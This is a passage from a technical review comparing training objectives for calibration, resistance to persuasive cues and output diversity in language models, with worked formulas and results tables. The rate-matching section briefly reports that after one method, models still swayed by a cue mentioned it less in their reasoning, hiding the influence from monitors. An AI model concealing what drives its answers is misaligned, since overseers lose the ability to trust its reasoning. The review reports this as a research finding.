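An answer key says which answer is right, but not how sure a model should be after seeing only part of the evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task where a program can calculate this exactly. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user weighs these by hidden preferences θ. After each round the assistant learns which flight the user preferred. The Bayesian program updates its beliefs by

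P(θ | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | θ) · P(θ | earlier choices)

and then recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

Qiu and colleagues had already fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 9B on this task. The first learned to give the program's recommendation in every round, even when the user turned out to prefer another flight, and the second learned to give the user's true choice. The first agreed with the program on 84 percent of test recommendations and the second on 69 percent, while the model without this fine-tuning was close to chance. Shuffling the order of the user's earlier choices, which should not matter, made no significant difference to either fine-tuned copy.

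True answers taught the model less than a program's guesses, probably because the true answers contain noise that the program's recommendations don't, which makes them harder to learn from a limited number of examples. After one round, even a perfect reasoner has to guess. If the evidence gives the three flights chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the third flight is the true choice one time in five, and each time the training pushes the model toward it. With unlimited data, these pushes would average out to the right probabilities, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

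It also leaves out the program's uncertainty. The program always recommends the flight it considers best, so a perfect imitator would give that flight a probability of 100 percent. The trained models did concentrate their choices more than the program's probabilities warranted. Even so, the first copy tended to be more uncertain when the program was. The entropy of its choices had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the second copy.

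Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activations. The first copy used its beliefs roughly as well as the Bayesian program would have, but the second had more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their sequence task, where models' predictions shifted but their choices did not.

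Agreement on recommendations is only an indirect test of rigidity, because the best flight can stay the same even when the model updates the belief behind its choice too little. The method also requires someone to specify every possible preference, how likely each one is at the start, and how each would affect the user's choices. That is possible for four numerical features of a flight, but hardly for an argument about history or medicine.

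### Rewards for accurate probabilities

The outcome of an event can replace such a calculation. Suppose a model states a probability q for an event whose warranted probability is p, and training charges it the Brier score, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. The expected charge is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty in the last column of the opening table, and the second does not depend on the model. So, given enough known outcomes, a developer can penalize the distance from the warranted belief without knowing that belief. The score penalizes rigidity if the training prompts include real evidence, and it penalizes drift if they include irrelevant remarks. Igoe and colleagues used this reward on biological evidence and corrected most of their model's overreaction.

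When a model also has to choose an answer, the reward can combine correctness and confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. They found that training with this reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

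If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². For the ambiguous X-ray discussed earlier, "yes" with 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average and "no" with 40 percent confidence earns 0.16. The best policy is therefore to say "yes" every time, with 60 percent confidence. This reward makes the stated confidence accurate but still trains the model to give the same answer every time. Users can learn how uncertain the answer is from the stated confidence, but not by sampling several answers, because the samples will all agree.

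The choice of scoring rule also matters. With the logarithmic score instead of the squared one, the same "yes" would score −0.07 on average, so a model could do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which would score 0. The squared score avoids this because the loss from a wrong forecast can never exceed 1.

Even a good reward can fail in the wrong algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO made models overconfident about random outcomes and that removing its division by the group's standard deviation fixed the problem. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model's stated probabilities for the X-ray are all close to 0.8, although the warranted value is 0.6. Raising the stated probability slightly improves the Brier reward at a rate of 0.4 if there is fluid and worsens it at a rate of 1.6 if there is none. On average the rate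 is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.6 = −0.4,

so training lowers the probability, and it stops at 0.6.

In GRPO, however, every sample in a group is scored against the same outcome. The rewards in a group are close together when there is fluid and four times as far apart when there is none. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the two cases produce equally strong updates in opposite directions. The average update becomes proportional to 0.6 − 0.4, which is positive whatever the stated probability is. Training therefore keeps raising the stated probability toward certainty, even though the average reward is highest at 0.6.

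### Matching how often a behavior occurs

Many faults have no outcome to score. A developer may only want the model to behave as it would have without a cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to a clean prompt and to the same prompt with a cue, then compare how often a chosen behavior occurs. Each response to the cued prompt earns

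−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if not, p is the behavior's rate under the cued prompt, and p₀ is its rate under the clean one.

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. Under the cued prompt, a response that picks that answer earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. If both rates were 40 percent, every response would earn zero. The reward favors matching the two distributions, so unlike a reward for agreement between samples, it does not push the model toward a single answer.

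GRPO's normalization weakens this property. The gap between the two rates multiplies every reward in the group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap's size and leaves only its direction. A tiny gap from sampling noise alone would then cause as large an update as a real gap. Imran and colleagues sample 128 responses per prompt, which keeps the noise small.

Researchers used two methods, BCT and rate matching, to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to resist one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on this cue and five other kinds. BCT, which trains a model to reproduce its answer to the same prompt without the cue, worked better on the cue used in training. On the other cues, both methods helped the Llama model about equally, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS on average.

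The two methods differed more in what the models disclosed. After BCT, models that still followed a cue mentioned it less often in their reasoning, which would make the influence harder for a monitor to detect. Rate matching significantly reduced such mentions for the training cue in GPT-OSS, but not for any of the five other cues. It needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but used far more computation because it required 128 responses to each of two prompts per question.

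All the cues pointed to wrong answers, so the trial tested only whether the objective reduces drift. If an argument in the prompt is sound, the model should pick the suggested answer more often than it did without the argument. Training it to match the clean rate would teach it not to. The formula allows p₀ to be set to a different target, but the developer would then have to know how much each argument should count.

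### Setting the mix of perspectives

For questions of value, a developer can choose the target directly. In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues add a third term to the RLHF objective:

E[ r ] − β D(π‖π_ref) − κ D(p‖q).

Here p is how often each perspective appears in the model's answers, q is how often the developer wants it to appear, and κ sets the strength of the new penalty. For a single prompt, the optimum gives perspective s a probability proportional to

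p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = κ/(κ + β),

where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF would give one side 92 percent of the answers and the target is 50. With κ equal to β, that side gets 77 percent, and with κ nine times as large as β it gets 56 percent.

The new penalty also limits how far probability shifts toward one side as the KL penalty weakens. If the best answer on one side has a reward 0.2 higher than the best on the other, ordinary RLHF gives that side nearly all the probability as β approaches zero. With the new penalty, κ fixed at 1 and an even target, that side's share approaches only 55 percent.

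Within each perspective, the optimum keeps the distribution that RLHF would have produced. If RLHF has reduced the individualist answers to one stock paragraph, the method changes how often that paragraph appears but does not add other individualist answers.

The practical version is less strict than the formula. A language model rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7, and the penalty applies to the ratings pooled over all relevant questions. So the model being trained can satisfy it by always taking one side on some questions and always the other side on the rest.

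Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural contrast and set a target distribution of answers for another. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded contrasts, which had no target, became as one-sided as usual, reaching 97 and 91 percent. In the second run, the improvement came mainly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24 to 14 percent. The target gave neutral answers no weight, so part of the improvement is just the model taking sides more often. The researchers left the effect on steerability to future work.

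### Learning to draw at random

Some requests specify an exact target distribution. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to output random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One version of the training used sampled numbers, and the other taught the models to match the exact probabilities of each next token. For example, if whole numbers from 10 to 29 are equally likely, the first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and each possible second digit should then have a 10 percent chance.

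Both versions came much closer to the right probabilities, even for six types of distribution that were not in their training. The improvement also carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B had named Wednesday about 80 percent of the time, and training cut this to roughly 40 percent. Four cities had made up 74 percent of Gemma-3-27B's answers. Their share fell to 15 percent after training on exact probabilities and 24 percent after training on sampled numbers.

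More varied answers did not always help users. With exact probabilities, utility on NoveltyBench rose for eight of the 12 models, while two others gave a larger number of distinct answers but of lower quality. Performance on the mathematics problems in GSM8K clearly declined. One would expect this decline from a method that teaches randomness without teaching when a question has only one answer, but the trial does not establish the cause.

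### Keeping the variety of pretraining

When no one can write down the right distribution, a developer can try to preserve the one that the model learned from ordinary text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split a response into what it is about, z, and how it is written, y. Their target for a prompt x is

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) Q(y|x,z), summed over all z,

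where R is the range of subjects from pretraining and Q is the way of responding from post-training.

One method puts short annotations, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", in front of passages in the pretraining text. The annotations stay in the fine-tuning examples, but fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict them, so the way it predicts annotations should change little. In use, the model first samples an annotation and then writes a response to fit it.

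They trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the entropy of features such as the setting and main character in stories:

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method recovered about 85 percent of the lost diversity at the largest size, compared with 73 and 56 percent at the smaller sizes. Accuracy on standard tests was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The method targets supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Karouzos and colleagues saw the largest loss of diversity, but Springer and colleagues did not follow it with preference training.

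The main obstacle is cost. Most of the benefit disappeared without annotated pretraining, so a developer cannot add the method to a finished base model. The method also assumes that the mix of subjects in web text is worth keeping. That may be reasonable for stories, but web text is a poor guide to how often a model should express each political view.

### Preferring rare answers among the good ones

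*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only which pairs of answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO on a model's own answers typically prefers the answer with the highest reward and rejects the one with the lowest. This method prefers the rarest answer whose reward is within a tolerance ρ of the highest, and rejects the most common answer whose reward is within ρ of the lowest. The tolerance is a percentage of the range between those two rewards, and when it is zero, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. The method resembles a rare-answer bonus or inverse probability scaling, but it leaves the loss unchanged.

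In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and job in a set format. The diversity score is the number of distinct entries divided by the number of valid responses, averaged over the three fields:

| Training | Diversity, percent | Valid responses, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| Diverse preference optimization | 54.1 | 99.8 |

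Here the method taught the format as well as DPO did and more than doubled the original diversity.

A tolerance of 30 percent gave 74.6 percent more diversity than DPO on lists of five words for a story, but the quality score was 6.4 percent lower. The effect on full stories was much smaller, with sets of 16 stories containing 15 percent more distinct words than with DPO. Their quality score was slightly below that of the untrained model. In that test, the trained model supplied only the keywords, and the original Llama model wrote the stories. Lanchantin and colleagues also measured diversity mainly by wording, which can vary while the ideas stay the same.

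The method needs no target distribution, but it has no natural stopping point because it always treats the rarer of two acceptable answers as better. If the reward model gives similar scores to two answers to a factual question, the method would favor the one to which the language model assigns the lower probability.

### Requirements and missing tests

The objectives differ in which fault they penalize and in what the developer has to supply:

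| Objective | Fault it penalizes | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-balanced training | Drift and rigidity | Correct answers |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | Drift and rigidity | The weight of each piece of evidence |
| Scoring-rule rewards | Inaccurate probabilities, including those due to drift or rigidity | Outcomes or correct answers |
| Rate matching | Drift | Clean and cued prompts, and a test for the behavior |
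| Stance-distribution matching | One-sided defaults | A target mix and a judge of stance |
| Training on random draws | Wrong frequencies | The exact distribution |
| Annotation-based training | Lost variety of subjects | Annotated pretraining text |
| Diverse preference optimization | Repetition | A reward model, a measure of rarity and a tolerance |

None of these trials measured drift, rigidity and diversity together. The persuasion trials tested drift and rigidity but did not check whether the models' answers to open-ended requests became more alike. They may have, because persuasion-balanced training ends with DPO, which reduced diversity in several of the comparisons described earlier. The trials aimed at diversity did not measure how far models' beliefs moved in response to evidence, so a model could do well in them and still be dogmatic or easily swayed.

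Combining the objectives takes more than adding their rewards, because they can conflict on the same prompt. For the ambiguous X-ray, Damani and colleagues' reward favors "yes" every time, while diverse preference optimization would favor "no" if the reward model scored both answers as acceptable. A developer who wants calibrated diagnoses and varied metaphors from one model must first decide which objective applies to which prompt.
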